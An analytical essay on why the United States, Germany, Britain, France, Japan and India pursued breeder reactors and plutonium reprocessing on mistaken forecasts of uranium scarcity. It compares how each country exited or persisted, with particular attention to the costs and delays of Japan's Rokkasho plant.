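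Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small molten-salt reactor, producing 8 megawatts of heat, from 1965 to 1969. In 1972 it proposed a demonstration programme that would cost $350 million over eleven years, less than the government spent on sodium breeders in 1975 alone. The Commission refused, partly because it wanted fewer candidates and partly because the design would breed slowly, an objection that was sound only if the forecast of rapid growth was right. A second proposal, for about $720 million, also failed, and in 1976 the government closed the project "for budgetary reasons". Cochran and colleagues add that the people who would have had to approve the money were already heavily committed to the sodium design.

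The Commission also assessed its own programme in three cost-benefit studies between 1968 and 1974, all of which favoured the breeder. The results were very sensitive to a few inputs, including the growth of electricity demand, the supply of uranium and the relative cost of building breeders, and the Commission chose optimistic values for them.

### Four assumptions

Frank von Hippel wrote the overview of the 2010 history for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts. He lists four assumptions behind the breeder programmes:

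1. Uranium is scarce, and large-scale nuclear power would soon exhaust the best deposits.
2. Breeders would quickly become competitive in cost with light-water reactors.
3. Breeders could be as safe and reliable as light-water reactors.
4. Governments could manage the risk that the plutonium would spread nuclear weapons.

He judges all four to be wrong, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

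The belief that uranium was scarce rested on errors about both supply and demand. Geologists kept finding more uranium. Discoveries in Kazakhstan in the 1960s and 1970s sharply raised Soviet estimates, and Lidsky and Miller mention very rich later finds in Canada and Australia. They also cite evidence from mining that recoverable uranium increases about 300-fold for every tenfold drop in ore grade. The 2007 edition of the Red Book, the international survey of uranium, listed about 5.5 million tonnes of known resources recoverable for less than $130 per kilogram, or about 80 years' supply at that year's rate of use. A separate estimate based on geological abundance put undiscovered resources in the same price range at 50 to 126 million tonnes.

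The error about demand was larger. In 1974 the Commission projected that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, enough to produce four times the electricity the country actually used that year. The Commission believed that American uranium could support less than 1,000 gigawatts of light-water reactors, but the actual fleet in 2008 was about 100. So even if the planners had been roughly right about the uranium, the country would not have needed breeders. The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake without private utilities or American vendors. It planned to add 67 gigawatts between 1981 and 1990 and added 25.

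The assumption about cost proved wrong wherever anyone built a breeder. Demonstration plants typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled reactors of similar size. First-of-a-kind plants are always expensive, but by 2010 few people still argued that even a mature breeder could cost less than 25% more to build than a water-cooled reactor. The supporting industry also fell short of official hopes.

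| What planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Clinch River demonstration breeder in Tennessee would cost $699 million (1972) | The estimate passed $4 billion by 1983, and nobody built the plant |
| France and its partners would complete two further 1,500-megawatt breeders by 1990 (1974) | Nobody built another breeder of commercial size |
| Britain's Atomic Energy Authority would reprocess used fuel for $15 per kilogram (late 1960s) | A 2005 study took $1,000 as its central value |

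The French and British expectations come from a memoir by the German nuclear engineer Klaus Janberg (2015). Inflation explains only part of the rise in reprocessing costs, since $15 in the late 1960s was worth less than $100 in 2005 dollars.

Breeder reactors were unreliable in almost every country. Light-water reactors eventually averaged about 80% of their capacity. France's Superphénix, the only breeder of commercial size, averaged less than 7% over its lifetime, and Detroit's Fermi 1 ran at 3.4% in 1971, after a partial meltdown in 1966 and four years of repairs. There is less evidence on catastrophic accidents. Sodium coolant has a safety advantage because it stays liquid at low pressure and will usually keep covering the core if a pipe breaks. But a melting fast-reactor core can collapse into a shape that strengthens the reaction and blow itself apart. In 1983 American analysts still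 had not agreed on an upper limit for the consequences of such an accident.

The risk of spreading nuclear weapons is the hardest to measure. The clearest evidence against the assumption is that India made a nuclear explosive in 1974 from the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder programme. Lidsky and Miller calculate that 100 gigawatts of breeders in Japan would move about 200 tonnes of plutonium through the fuel cycle every year, and 5 to 10 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Inspectors who could account for 99.9% of the plutonium would still lose track of enough for at least 20 bombs. Better safeguards or international control could make this tolerable, but Lidsky and Miller point out that a country under international control would lose some of the independence it wanted from breeders.

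### The break-even price

A breeder costs more to build than a light-water reactor but uses less uranium, so at some uranium price the saving covers the extra construction cost. Suppose a breeder costs $1,000 more per kilowatt, about 25% of the $4,000 that Cochran and colleagues assumed in 2010, and that interest and repayment come to 10% of the extra cost each year. For a one-gigawatt plant, that is $100 million a year. A light-water reactor of the same size uses about 180 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and a breeder uses almost none.

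$100 million ÷ 180,000 kg ≈ $556 per kg

Below that price the light-water reactor is cheaper, even without counting the extra cost of reprocessing and making plutonium fuel. In the 2005 study, Matthew Bunn and colleagues assumed a construction gap of only $200 per kilowatt and still calculated a break-even price of $340 per kilogram. By the formula above, the construction gap accounts for about $110 of this and the fuel cycle for roughly $230.

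Traders usually quote uranium in dollars per pound of uranium oxide. A price of $100 per pound equals $260 per kilogram of uranium.

| | $ per pound of oxide | $ per kg of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even, $1,000 per kilowatt extra, free reprocessing | 214 | 556 |
| Break-even, $200 per kilowatt extra, reprocessing included | 131 | 340 |
| Highest spot price ever, May 2007 | 148 | 385 |
| Long-term contract price, 17 November 2026 | 99 | 257 |
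| Spot price, 1 December 2026 | 90 | 234 |
| Average paid by US reactor operators, 2025 | 58 | 152 |
| Spot price, January 2020 | 25 | 64 |

The 2007 peak and the two late-2026 prices come from the German market report *Uranpreis* (2026), the 2025 average from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), and the 2020 price from Cameco's *Uranium Price*. The spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, exceeded the lower of the two break-even prices only briefly, in 2007, but a breeder needs a high price for decades. Spot prices also affect few purchases, since American operators bought 87% of their 2025 uranium under long-term contracts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report* (2026). The break-even figures are in 2005 to 2010 money, so inflation makes the comparison with today's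 prices more favorable to the breeder than it should be.

The result depends on the cost of capital. A government that lends at 4% over 40 years has to recover about 5% of the capital each year instead of 10%, which halves the first break-even price to $278, not far above today's long-term price. The $278 excludes the cost of reprocessing. At the 10% charge, today's spot price would justify spending about $420 more per kilowatt on a breeder, but only if reprocessing were free.

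Until late 1975, the U.S. government assumed that breeders would cost the same as light-water reactors within 15 years. In 1977 it instead assumed that they would always cost 25 to 75% more, which implied that they would break even only at a uranium price of $450 to $1,350 per kilogram. Between the price peaks of the late 1970s and 2007, uranium sold for less than $50 per kilogram in 2006 dollars.

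The uranium price rose by 629% between January 1973 and May 1978, according to Sprott's *Uranium Bull is Still Intact on Long-Term Fundamentals* (2025), which misled people into thinking the predicted shortage had arrived. Cochran and colleagues attribute the rise to expectations that nuclear power would expand enormously. The forecast that justified the breeder was therefore helping to raise the price that seemed to confirm it. The expansion did not happen, and utilities spent the following decades selling off the uranium they had stockpiled.

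### Was the light-water reactor a mistake too?

The planners meant the light-water reactor to be a stopgap that breeders would largely replace by 1990, and Lidsky and Miller argue that its faults were tolerable only for that reason. They say the US Navy chose it for submarines because engineers understood water and steam and because it produced a lot of power in a small space. When the United States wanted a civilian reactor quickly after 1953, to compete with Britain and the Soviet Union, no other American design was as close to ready. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan made this history a standard example of technological lock-in. He argued that light water was an inferior technology that won because the Navy had given it a head start, and that increasing returns then entrenched it.

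General Electric sold its first complete nuclear plants at a loss. A vice-president explained in 1970 that if the company had not forced utilities to build them, a competing technology might have overtaken its own and "we'd end up with nothing". Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to subsidise early customers until the market adopts it, but General Electric subsidised its own design because it feared that a better one might appear.

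The argument that the design is inferior rests mainly on safety. A submarine reactor's dense core is a liability on land, because a fuel rod can begin to break down after only ten seconds without cooling water at its surface. Designers therefore added layers of backup systems. The early plants, of 200 to 400 megawatts, also had a containment dome that could be relied on to hold in a major accident. But the backup systems cost much the same whatever the size of the plant, so utilities built larger ones, and above about 500 to 600 megawatts engineers could no longer guarantee that the dome would hold. The backup systems alone then had to keep the failure rate to one in a million years per reactor, which no test can demonstrate.

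This shows that the light-water reactor has a serious weakness, but not that the alternatives would have been better. The United States did build a commercial gas-cooled plant, at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, but its operator closed it in 1989 after 13 years of continuing problems. One early plant is hardly a fair test against a design that had been through many generations, but it doesn't show that gas cooling was better either. No utility has run a commercial molten-salt reactor, so estimates of its savings come from design studies. Lidsky designed helium-cooled plants of the kind he and Miller recommend. They expected the number of American reactors to fall substantially in the ten years after 1998, yet the country still had about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008. MIT's researchers, who had no need to defend the breeder, advised staying with light water for most of this century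 while studying other designs.

The case passes David's modest test for path dependence, since several designs were possible and submarines strongly influenced the choice. Nobody has shown that it passes Liebowitz and Margolis's stricter test, because the merits of the rival designs remain unproven. Shaw came closest to naming a better alternative when he mentioned new systems with a potential economic gain, but his own agency had declined to pay to find out whether that gain was real.

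### The early dissenters

In November 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would remove the sodium-cooled reactor from the submarine *Seawolf*. Its steam plant had leaked, and he described such reactors as "expensive to build, complex to operate", prone to long shutdowns after minor faults, and slow to repair. Later experience with breeders has mostly confirmed his judgment. The Commission had approved construction of Fermi 1 three months earlier, and its owners began pouring the concrete that December.

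Rickover's warning made little difference because it concerned engineering, while the case for breeders rested on fuel supply. He could replace his sodium reactor with a water-cooled one that already worked in another submarine. A power planner who believed that water-cooled reactors would run out of uranium had no such substitute, and would see leaks and slow repairs as problems for engineers to solve. Rickover himself pursued breeding in the 1970s, when he directed a project at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to breed fuel from thorium in a light-water reactor. Oak Ridge's molten-salt engineers also wanted a breeder, but of a different kind. The early disagreements were mostly about which breeder to build, and did not concern the forecasts of uranium and demand.

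Critics attacked the breeder's economics directly in 1974. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, summarized their case around the beginning of 1975. They argued that better estimates of uranium reserves made a large price rise unlikely for a long time, and that the breeder cost so much more to build than a light-water reactor that it would not be cheaper overall even under pessimistic assumptions about uranium. Estimates for Clinch River had passed $3,000 per kilowatt, about five times the cost of light-water capacity. The breeder's advocates blamed that plant's design rather than the technology. The article predicted that the budget would shift, but not sharply or quickly enough to satisfy the critics.

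Janberg reached a similar conclusion from inside the industry. In the late 1960s he believed, like nearly every nuclear engineer he knew, that breeders would supply unlimited cheap electricity. He worked for General Electric's breeder group and then for a German utility that was helping to build Superphénix. At the utility, he compared the materials that each type of reactor required and found that breeders would always cost at least 30 to 50% more to build. He called these comparisons simple, and they used no secret data, which suggests that any engineer could have made them.

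Officials therefore had good reason to doubt the plan from about 1974 to 1977, though rising uranium prices gave them a respectable excuse to continue. Before then, the belief that uranium was scarce was a reasonable reading of poor evidence. The belief influenced researchers for much longer. When the MIT study appeared, one of its contributors, Charles Forsberg, said that there had been very little research on the fuel cycle for about 30 years, and that "people hadn't gone back and looked at the underlying assumptions".

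### The case for breeders today

Pshakin, the dissenter among the panel's contributors, gives the best engineering case for breeders. He writes that Soviet builders met no insoluble problem in constructing their two large fast reactors. The larger, BN-600, has run since 1980 and had 27 sodium leaks and 14 fires by 1997. Crews put out the fires without casualties, and separate steam-generator modules let them make repairs while the reactor kept running. He concludes that sodium fires are not a major safety issue. Von Hippel interprets the same record differently, crediting BN-600's respectable output to operators who were willing to keep running it despite the fires.

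The two are much closer on cost. Pshakin puts the newer BN-800 at about 40% more per kilowatt than Russia's standard light-water reactor, or roughly $800 to $900 more. By the calculation above, uranium would have to cost about $440 to $500 per kilogram to justify the difference, before counting the cost of reprocessing. He also reports that Russia's large fast reactors had run mostly on enriched uranium, and that nobody there had yet tested the full cycle of breeding, separating and reusing plutonium at commercial scale. His evidence supports the claim that sodium-cooled reactors can work, but does little to show that they are economical.

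Other defenders give reasons besides price, such as that a country with no uranium of its own may want protection against a cut-off. Lidsky and Miller replied in 1998 that Japan could stockpile ten years' supply for less than $1.5 billion, far below the cost of one breeder. The same stockpile would cost about $13 billion at today's spot price, so their reply is now somewhat weaker. For the longer term, they proposed extracting uranium from seawater, which holds about four billion tonnes of it. Japanese researchers estimated in 1993 that they could do this for about $100 per pound (more than $200 in today's money), but the pilot plant that Lidsky and Miller describe had recovered only 15.5 kilograms.

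The case for using fast reactors to burn long-lived waste does not depend on uranium being scarce. However, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1996 that reducing the world's stock of the relevant elements by 99% would take hundreds of years, at very high cost and with marginal benefit.

Forecasts of rapid growth have also returned. By October 2026, 39 countries had endorsed a declaration to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, according to the investment firm Sprott in Kitco's *Uranium miners* (2026). The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, calculates that national targets and identified projects could take the world from about 400 gigawatts to 1,457. Capacity would then double roughly every 13 years, not much slower than planners expected in the 1970s. Rosatom's *Uranium* cites an industry projection that yearly uranium demand will rise from 67,000 tonnes to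 more than 150,000 by 2040. Rosatom builds breeders and Sprott sells uranium funds, so both gain if buyers expect a shortage.

The official estimate is less alarming. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* puts identified resources at 7.9 million tonnes at the start of 2023, enough for high growth through 2050 and beyond if companies invest in new mines. The ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025) reports that if capacity stayed level after 2050, cumulative demand could exceed that figure between the 2080s and the 2110s. Identified resources are a poor guide to supply that far ahead, because companies look for more uranium when the price rises. Their spending on exploration and mine development had climbed to $800 million a year by 2022.

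Even Sprott agrees that geology does not limit the uranium supply. It argues that new mines take 15 to 20 years to open, and that output has risen by only about 50% since 2020 while prices have tripled. Such a slow response could cause a shortage, but breeders would not relieve it quickly, since the MIT researchers estimate that changing the fuel cycle takes 50 to 100 years. A possible shortage late in the century is a better reason to keep studying fast reactors, which costs far less than building a fleet of them.

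## How six countries handled the same mistake

In the mid-1970s the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Japan and India were all planning for breeder reactors, based on much the same forecast of scarce uranium. Their policies diverged once the forecast began to fail. The United States had dropped its main breeder by 1983, while Japan is still trying to finish a plant that was part of the same strategy.

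Each government had committed to both the breeder and reprocessing, which would supply plutonium for the first breeders' cores. *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2015) describes the usual method of reprocessing. Operators chop up used fuel rods, dissolve the contents in hot nitric acid and mix the solution with an organic solvent. The uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, and the intensely radioactive fission products stay in the acid. The operators are left with plutonium to guard, liquid waste to turn into glass, and a contaminated building.

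| Country | Main breeder project | Reprocessing of power-reactor fuel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Clinch River, cancelled in 1983 before construction | Stopped in 1972 |
| Germany | Kalkar, finished but abandoned in 1991 | Gave up its own large plant in 1989 and shipments abroad in 2005 |
| Britain | Dounreay, closed in 1994 | Stopped in 2022 |
| France | Superphénix, closed in 1998 | Continues |
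| Japan | Monju, abandoned in 2016 | Main plant still unfinished |
| India | Kalpakkam prototype, never abandoned | Continues |

Five of the six gave up their main breeder, but only three have given up reprocessing.

### The United States and Germany

By 1976 American companies had finished or nearly finished three commercial reprocessing plants, and none was running. West Valley, in New York, had closed in 1972 after six years. General Electric had completed a plant in Illinois and then concluded that it would not work. The third, at Barnwell in South Carolina, had no operating licence. The government therefore had little to lose by ending the policy of reprocessing, and India's 1974 nuclear explosion had given it a reason to do so. On 28 October 1976 President Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead until the world could control the risk that it would spread nuclear weapons.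 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely on 7 April 1977.

Presidents Ford and Carter deferred commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel mainly out of concern about weapons, though the government was also losing faith in the economics of breeder reactors. President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company came forward to reprocess fuel commercially. This suggests cost would have kept the industry out even without the deferral, although investors may also have feared that a later president would reinstate it.

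The Clinch River breeder was harder to stop. Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, but Congress kept funding it for six more years. The cost estimate had grown nearly sixfold, and the utilities had fixed their contribution at about $250 million, so taxpayers bore almost all of the cost. Because the project needed a new budget vote every year, its opponents had to win only once to end it. Environmentalists who opposed plutonium fuel eventually joined conservatives who opposed the subsidy, and on 26 October 1983 the Senate refused further money by 56 votes to 40. The government had spent about $1.7 billion.

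The United States still had to put the used fuel somewhere. In 1982 Congress promised that the government would start collecting it in 1998, in return for a fee on nuclear electricity. The government never did, and it has paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages. The utilities store the fuel at their power stations, first in cooling pools and then in dry casks, which are sealed, air-cooled containers of steel and concrete. Nobody regards this as a permanent solution, but it lets American reactors run without reprocessing.

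Germany had gone further than the United States when the forecast failed. Construction of the Kalkar breeder had begun in 1973, and German law favoured reprocessing over burying used fuel. The industry planned a very large reprocessing plant at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. In 1979, after mass protests, the state's conservative premier, Ernst Albrecht, said the plant was politically unenforceable, although he supported nuclear power. The industry moved the project to Wackersdorf in Bavaria and began building in 1985. In 1989 the utility VEBA agreed to send fuel to France instead, at a much lower price, and the industry abandoned Wackersdorf after spending about 2.6 billion marks.

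Engineers had finished Kalkar by then, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia would not license it to start. The federal government abandoned it in March 1991, at a total cost of about 7 billion marks, and the site is now an amusement park. In 1994 the federal parliament allowed utilities to bury used fuel directly, and a later law ended shipments for reprocessing from July 2005. The French contracts had made it easier for a German utility to drop an expensive domestic plant without admitting that the policy was wrong. The policy lapsed gradually over the next 16 years, during which Germany still paid French and British plants to separate its plutonium.

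### Britain and France

In July 1988 the British government announced that it would stop funding the prototype breeder at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 1994, saying that the country would not need commercial breeders for several decades. So in Britain the failure of the original belief did contribute directly to the exit. But the government kept building the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England. THORP began work in March 1994, the same month that Dounreay's breeder shut down.

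THORP survived because of its customers. Ministers approved it in 1978, after a long public inquiry, partly to earn money from abroad, and foreign utilities, above all in Japan and Germany, paid for much of the construction in advance. Cancelling it in the early 1990s would have meant writing off a £1.8 billion plant and settling with those customers. A leak kept it shut for most of 2005 to 2007. It closed in November 2018, after handling about 9,300 tonnes of fuel, because the contracts covered a fixed quantity and virtually nobody renewed them. Another plant at Sellafield, which handled fuel from Britain's older reactors, ran until July 2022.

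By then Britain had about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, some 24 tonnes of which belonged to foreign customers. At 5 to 10 kilograms a weapon, the total is enough for 14,000 to 28,000 bombs. The government first planned to turn it into mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides for ordinary reactors. But the Sellafield plant meant to make 120 tonnes of this fuel a year made about 13 tonnes in a decade, and its operator closed it in 2011 when the Fukushima accident removed its Japanese market. Ministers still preferred MOX later that year. In January 2025, 37 years after announcing the end of the breeder programme, the government decided to immobilise the plutonium in a stable solid for eventual burial. The work will take decades.

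Cochran and colleagues put the total cost of France's Superphénix at 65 billion francs, or $14 billion in 2007 money. Italian and German utilities had shared in the project, and the reactor had spent most of its life under repair. By 1994 it could no longer be justified as a power station, so the government relicensed it as a research reactor, partly to study whether it could burn long-lived waste. Three years later a new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, whose coalition included the Greens, announced its closure.

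Jospin's government did not close the reprocessing plant at La Hague, in Normandy. By then the national utility, Électricité de France, was using plutonium from the plant in ordinary reactors, where MOX, a mix of plutonium and uranium oxides, now makes up about 10% of the fuel. A government review in 2000 found that producing MOX, including the reprocessing, cost five times as much as the uranium fuel it replaced. Fees from German, Japanese and other customers covered some of the difference until those customers left. Électricité de France then began demanding lower prices from the reprocessing company, which the state also owned. In 2024 ministers decided to keep La Hague open beyond 2040 and to plan for its replacement.

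La Hague works reliably, unlike most of the plants in this comparison. A government that closed it would lose a functioning industry and thousands of jobs in a remote district, and would still have to pay to dismantle the plant. The French decision may therefore be mistaken but still easier to defend than the Japanese one.

### Rokkasho

Japan's breeder, Monju, ran for a few months before a sodium leak and fire in December 1995. It restarted briefly in 2010, and in December 2016 the government decided to scrap it. The project to build a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, a village in Aomori prefecture in the far north of Japan's main island, has outlasted Monju. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, owned mostly by the country's nuclear utilities, began construction in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997, but it has since moved the completion date 27 times.

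Some of the delays were technical. Tests with real used fuel began in 2006 but stopped for about three and a half years because of problems in the furnace that melts the liquid waste into glass. The government tightened its safety standards after the Fukushima accident, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority has been checking the plant against them ever since. It accepted the basic design in 2020 and then turned to the details. *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (Suzuki, 2023) quotes the regulator telling the company that it did not understand its own permit well enough to confirm that the design was adequate. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) notes that the regulator also worried that the project was "schedule-driven".

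The latest deadline is 31 March 2027, the end of Japan's fiscal year 2026, and few people outside the government expect the company to meet it. In May 2026, Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported that the company still had to explain 26 of some 700 items to the regulator, about six months after its own target date for finishing. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, said completion "will definitely be delayed", while the government's chief spokesman said the deadline was unchanged. On 3 July an official from the national energy agency visited the governor and conceded that the plant might be late, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). The governor asked him for a new schedule that the company could realistically meet.

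The company now wants to declare the Rokkasho plant complete before testing the troublesome furnace, and the regulator has yet to agree. Even on the schedule the company published on 28 January, the first reprocessing would come in the second half of fiscal year 2027, and the plant would reach 400 tonnes of fuel a year, half its design capacity, in fiscal year 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026).

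The company's first estimate of the construction cost was about 760 billion yen. By 2025 it had reached 3.7 trillion yen, or about $25 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again*. Adding 40 years of operation and the eventual dismantling brings the total to 15.6 trillion yen, or $104 billion. If the plant handled its full 800 tonnes every year for 40 years, it would reprocess 32,000 tonnes:

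$104 billion ÷ 32 million kg = $3,250 per kg

That is more than three times the $1,000 that Bunn and colleagues used as their central value in 2005, and any year below full capacity raises it. Construction accounts for less than a quarter of the total, so most of the money is for future years. Cancelling would not save all of it, because tests have already contaminated the plant and someone must clean it up. But full operation would contaminate the plant much more heavily, so the long delay has kept the cleanup cheaper than it would be after a full start.

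### Why Japan keeps building it

Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice-chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission and a long-standing critic of the project, gives four reasons why it has survived. They are easier to understand as steps, because each one rules out a way of avoiding another.

Japan has nowhere else to put its used nuclear fuel. The fuel has to cool in a pool beside the reactor, and once that pool is full, the operator cannot refuel and must shut the reactor down. Utilities used to make room in their pools by sending fuel to Rokkasho, where the storage pool can hold 3,000 tonnes and is almost full. Tokyo Electric Power alone had about 890 tonnes there, according to Nation Thailand's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025). Japan needs even more space now that it has restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The Associated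 Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reports that the country is running out of room for used fuel and has no viable plan to dispose of it.

The utilities promised the towns around their reactors, at least tacitly, that they would take the used fuel away for reprocessing. The company also signed an agreement with Rokkasho and Aomori that if reprocessing met "severe difficulties", it would consider measures that included sending the fuel back. The towns with reactors were not parties to this agreement, so they could refuse the fuel. If the government cancelled the plant, Aomori could demand that the fuel be removed, and full storage pools could force reactors to close.

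This has already worked as a threat. After the Fukushima accident, the government considered letting utilities bury used fuel directly. Rokkasho's village assembly formally stated that if the policy changed, the village would refuse waste returning from Britain and France, require the removal of what it already held, and expect compensation. The government kept the policy. Suzuki reports that the president of Japan Nuclear Fuel had privately suggested the statement, so the apparently local objection came partly from the company that the policy kept in business.

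The alternative storage also depends on the plant. Mutsu, a city near Rokkasho, has a dry-cask store that accepts fuel only on the understanding that reprocessing will go ahead, because residents fear that the fuel would otherwise stay forever. *Aomori Blocks 2026 Spent-Fuel Shipment to Mutsu Interim Storage*, a summary by the automated news service Particle.news and a weak source, reports that the governor barred a shipment of about 60 tonnes in fiscal year 2026 because of Rokkasho's delays. The utilities therefore cannot rely on the store to give them time for a better decision about the plant.

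The Rokkasho project is funded whether it works or not. Each year the utilities pay a reprocessing fee on the fuel they have used and recover it from customers. The fee covers the company's costs when it postpones completion, so delays do not ruin it as they would an ordinary builder. Some of the company's shareholders are also its contractors, and they have little reason to question rising costs. The law reserves the fund that holds the fees for reprocessing, so it cannot be used to shut the plant down. A minister who wanted to close Rokkasho would have to find the money elsewhere, even though closing it would save money overall.

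Japanese law reinforces the commitment to reprocessing. Applicants for a reactor licence must name a method of final disposal, and the utilities named reprocessing. A 2016 law then obliged them to pay the reprocessing fee on all their spent fuel, and the law on high-level waste still rules out direct burial. In 2012 the reactor law dropped its requirement that disposal follow national reprocessing policy, but this changed little because the other rules remained.

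Finally, the officials who might change this move to a new post every two or three years, so their horizon is even shorter than the minister's four years. Anyone who reopened the question would immediately face a quarrel with Aomori and the utilities, and a successor would get the credit.

The fee, the licensing rules and the signed agreement are documented, but the motives of rotating officials are Suzuki's interpretation. The claim that the fuel has nowhere to go is also weaker than it sounds, because Saga prefecture and the town of Genkai have agreed to host dry casks at their own power station from fiscal year 2027. If other towns followed, the government could deal with storage separately from reprocessing. Suzuki proposes that it guarantee to remove the casks after a fixed period, legalise direct burial, and let the fund pay for closing Rokkasho, none of which requires new technology.

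Japan already owns so much plutonium that it has little use for more. Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) puts the stockpile at about 44.4 tonnes in March 2026, most of it in Britain and France. Four reactors can use MOX, and the utilities plan to use 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal year 2026, 0.7 in 2027 and none in 2028. At 0.7 tonnes a year, the existing stock would last 63 years. Rokkasho would separate 3.2 tonnes in 2030, more than four times that rate, and the fuel plant beside it is not due to make its first MOX until that year. The Commission projects that the stockpile will fall to 43.6 tonnes and then rise to as much as 45.0 by March 2029.

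In 2018 the Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stockpile and separating plutonium only when utilities had a credible plan to use it. Taken literally, this would keep Rokkasho well below its capacity for years. But the policy is not legally binding, and the Commission can only advise the government on whether a plan is credible. The Commission now says the increase is temporary because plutonium takes about four years to get from separation to a power station.

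### India

India never tried to abandon its breeder programme. The programme began with Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the country's nuclear establishment in the 1940s and 1950s. He proposed to use India's modest uranium to make plutonium, use the plutonium in breeders, and eventually run reactors on the country's plentiful thorium. After India used plutonium from the same programme in its 1974 nuclear test, other countries largely cut it off from the uranium market, so the belief that uranium would be scarce, though false for the world, became roughly true for India.

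In 2008, suppliers agreed to resume trade, which removed most of the constraint. India kept building its 500-megawatt prototype breeder at Kalpakkam, near Chennai. Construction had started in 2004, with completion due in 2010 and a budget of about 35 billion rupees, which later rose to about 57 billion. Engineers began loading the core in March 2024, more than 13 years behind schedule.

India had another reason besides fuel supply to persist with breeders. While negotiating with the United States in 2006, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, Anil Kakodkar, refused to put the breeders under international inspection, citing the country's nuclear deterrent as well as its energy security. A government that wants the option of using breeder plutonium in weapons has a reason to build breeders at any uranium price. India is therefore a poor example of a mistaken belief sustaining a policy,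 and its case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which belief a policy depends on.

### New reasons for separating plutonium

France and Japan had lost their original reason for reprocessing and needed others. The first was MOX fuel, which saves uranium, but not much. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated in 2015 that uranium accounts for about 2% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. If MOX provides 10% of a country's nuclear fuel, the uranium saved is worth about 0.2% of the cost of the electricity, or about 0.6% if the price of uranium triples. France was paying five times as much for MOX as for ordinary uranium fuel.

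Advocates of reprocessing also argue that if fast reactors burned up the longest-lived elements in nuclear waste, it would be easier to find somewhere to bury the rest. But France and Japan reuse plutonium as MOX fuel in ordinary reactors, which are poor at splitting some of its isotopes. These isotopes build up in the used fuel, so the policy delivers little of this benefit. The benefit is also smaller than it seems. A risk assessment for Sweden's planned repository found that plutonium would not dominate the radiation doses from a leak after 100,000 years, because it barely dissolves in deep groundwater. Reprocessing creates hazards too, including routine radioactive releases and large tanks of liquid waste.

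Supporters of Rokkasho now also argue that it would make Japan's fuel supply more secure. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) cites geopolitical risk and rising uranium prices as reasons to make MOX at home. This is a milder form of the old scarcity argument. But the forum represents the industry, and Rokkasho would contribute little to the country's fuel supply.

A replacement reason for reprocessing is more credible if it persuades people who have no plant to protect. Foreign utilities knew as much as the French and British operators about waste and uranium prices, and virtually none renewed their contracts when they ended. Finland and Sweden, which had no large reprocessing industry, chose to bury their used fuel directly. Cochran and colleagues write that a reprocessing plant provides "an interim destination" for used fuel, which is perhaps the reason that matters most to governments.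 Plants do provide this service, but dry casks provide it much more cheaply.

The United States became an exception in 2025. On 23 May President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Energy to recommend a national policy on reprocessing. The order also halted most of a programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium, so that companies could use the material as reactor fuel. In September the reactor developer Oklo announced plans for a fuel-recycling centre in Tennessee costing up to $1.68 billion.

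These reasons are partly new. The administration is worried about the supply of enriched uranium, much of which came from Russia, and about fuel for new kinds of reactor that need higher enrichment than today's. The bottleneck is now enrichment capacity, whereas it used to be ore. The old explanation that an entrenched industry invents reasons fits poorly, because America had no working commercial reprocessing plant to protect. But the companies stand to receive plutonium that the government has already paid to produce, so their enthusiasm does not show that reprocessing ordinary used fuel would be profitable. Building more enrichment plants would address the shortage more directly.

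### What the comparison can isolate

All six countries shared the belief, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently after it failed. Dependence on imported energy doesn't explain much either, since Germany and Japan both import most of their fuel, yet Germany left. Japan may have felt more exposed as an island without power lines to its neighbours, but that is at least as good a reason to stockpile uranium as to build Rokkasho.

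The amount of plant already built looks like a better explanation, since the United States had the least and left first, and France had the most and stayed. Japan and Germany don't fit this pattern. Japan kept Rokkasho, which has never operated commercially, and Germany abandoned a breeder that was ready to start. Rokkasho held thousands of tonnes of used fuel from elsewhere before anyone seriously tried to cancel it, while Gorleben held none when Lower Saxony objected. Local governments had great leverage in both countries, but Lower Saxony used it to block the plant and the local government in Japan used it to keep Rokkasho. The strength of the local veto alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

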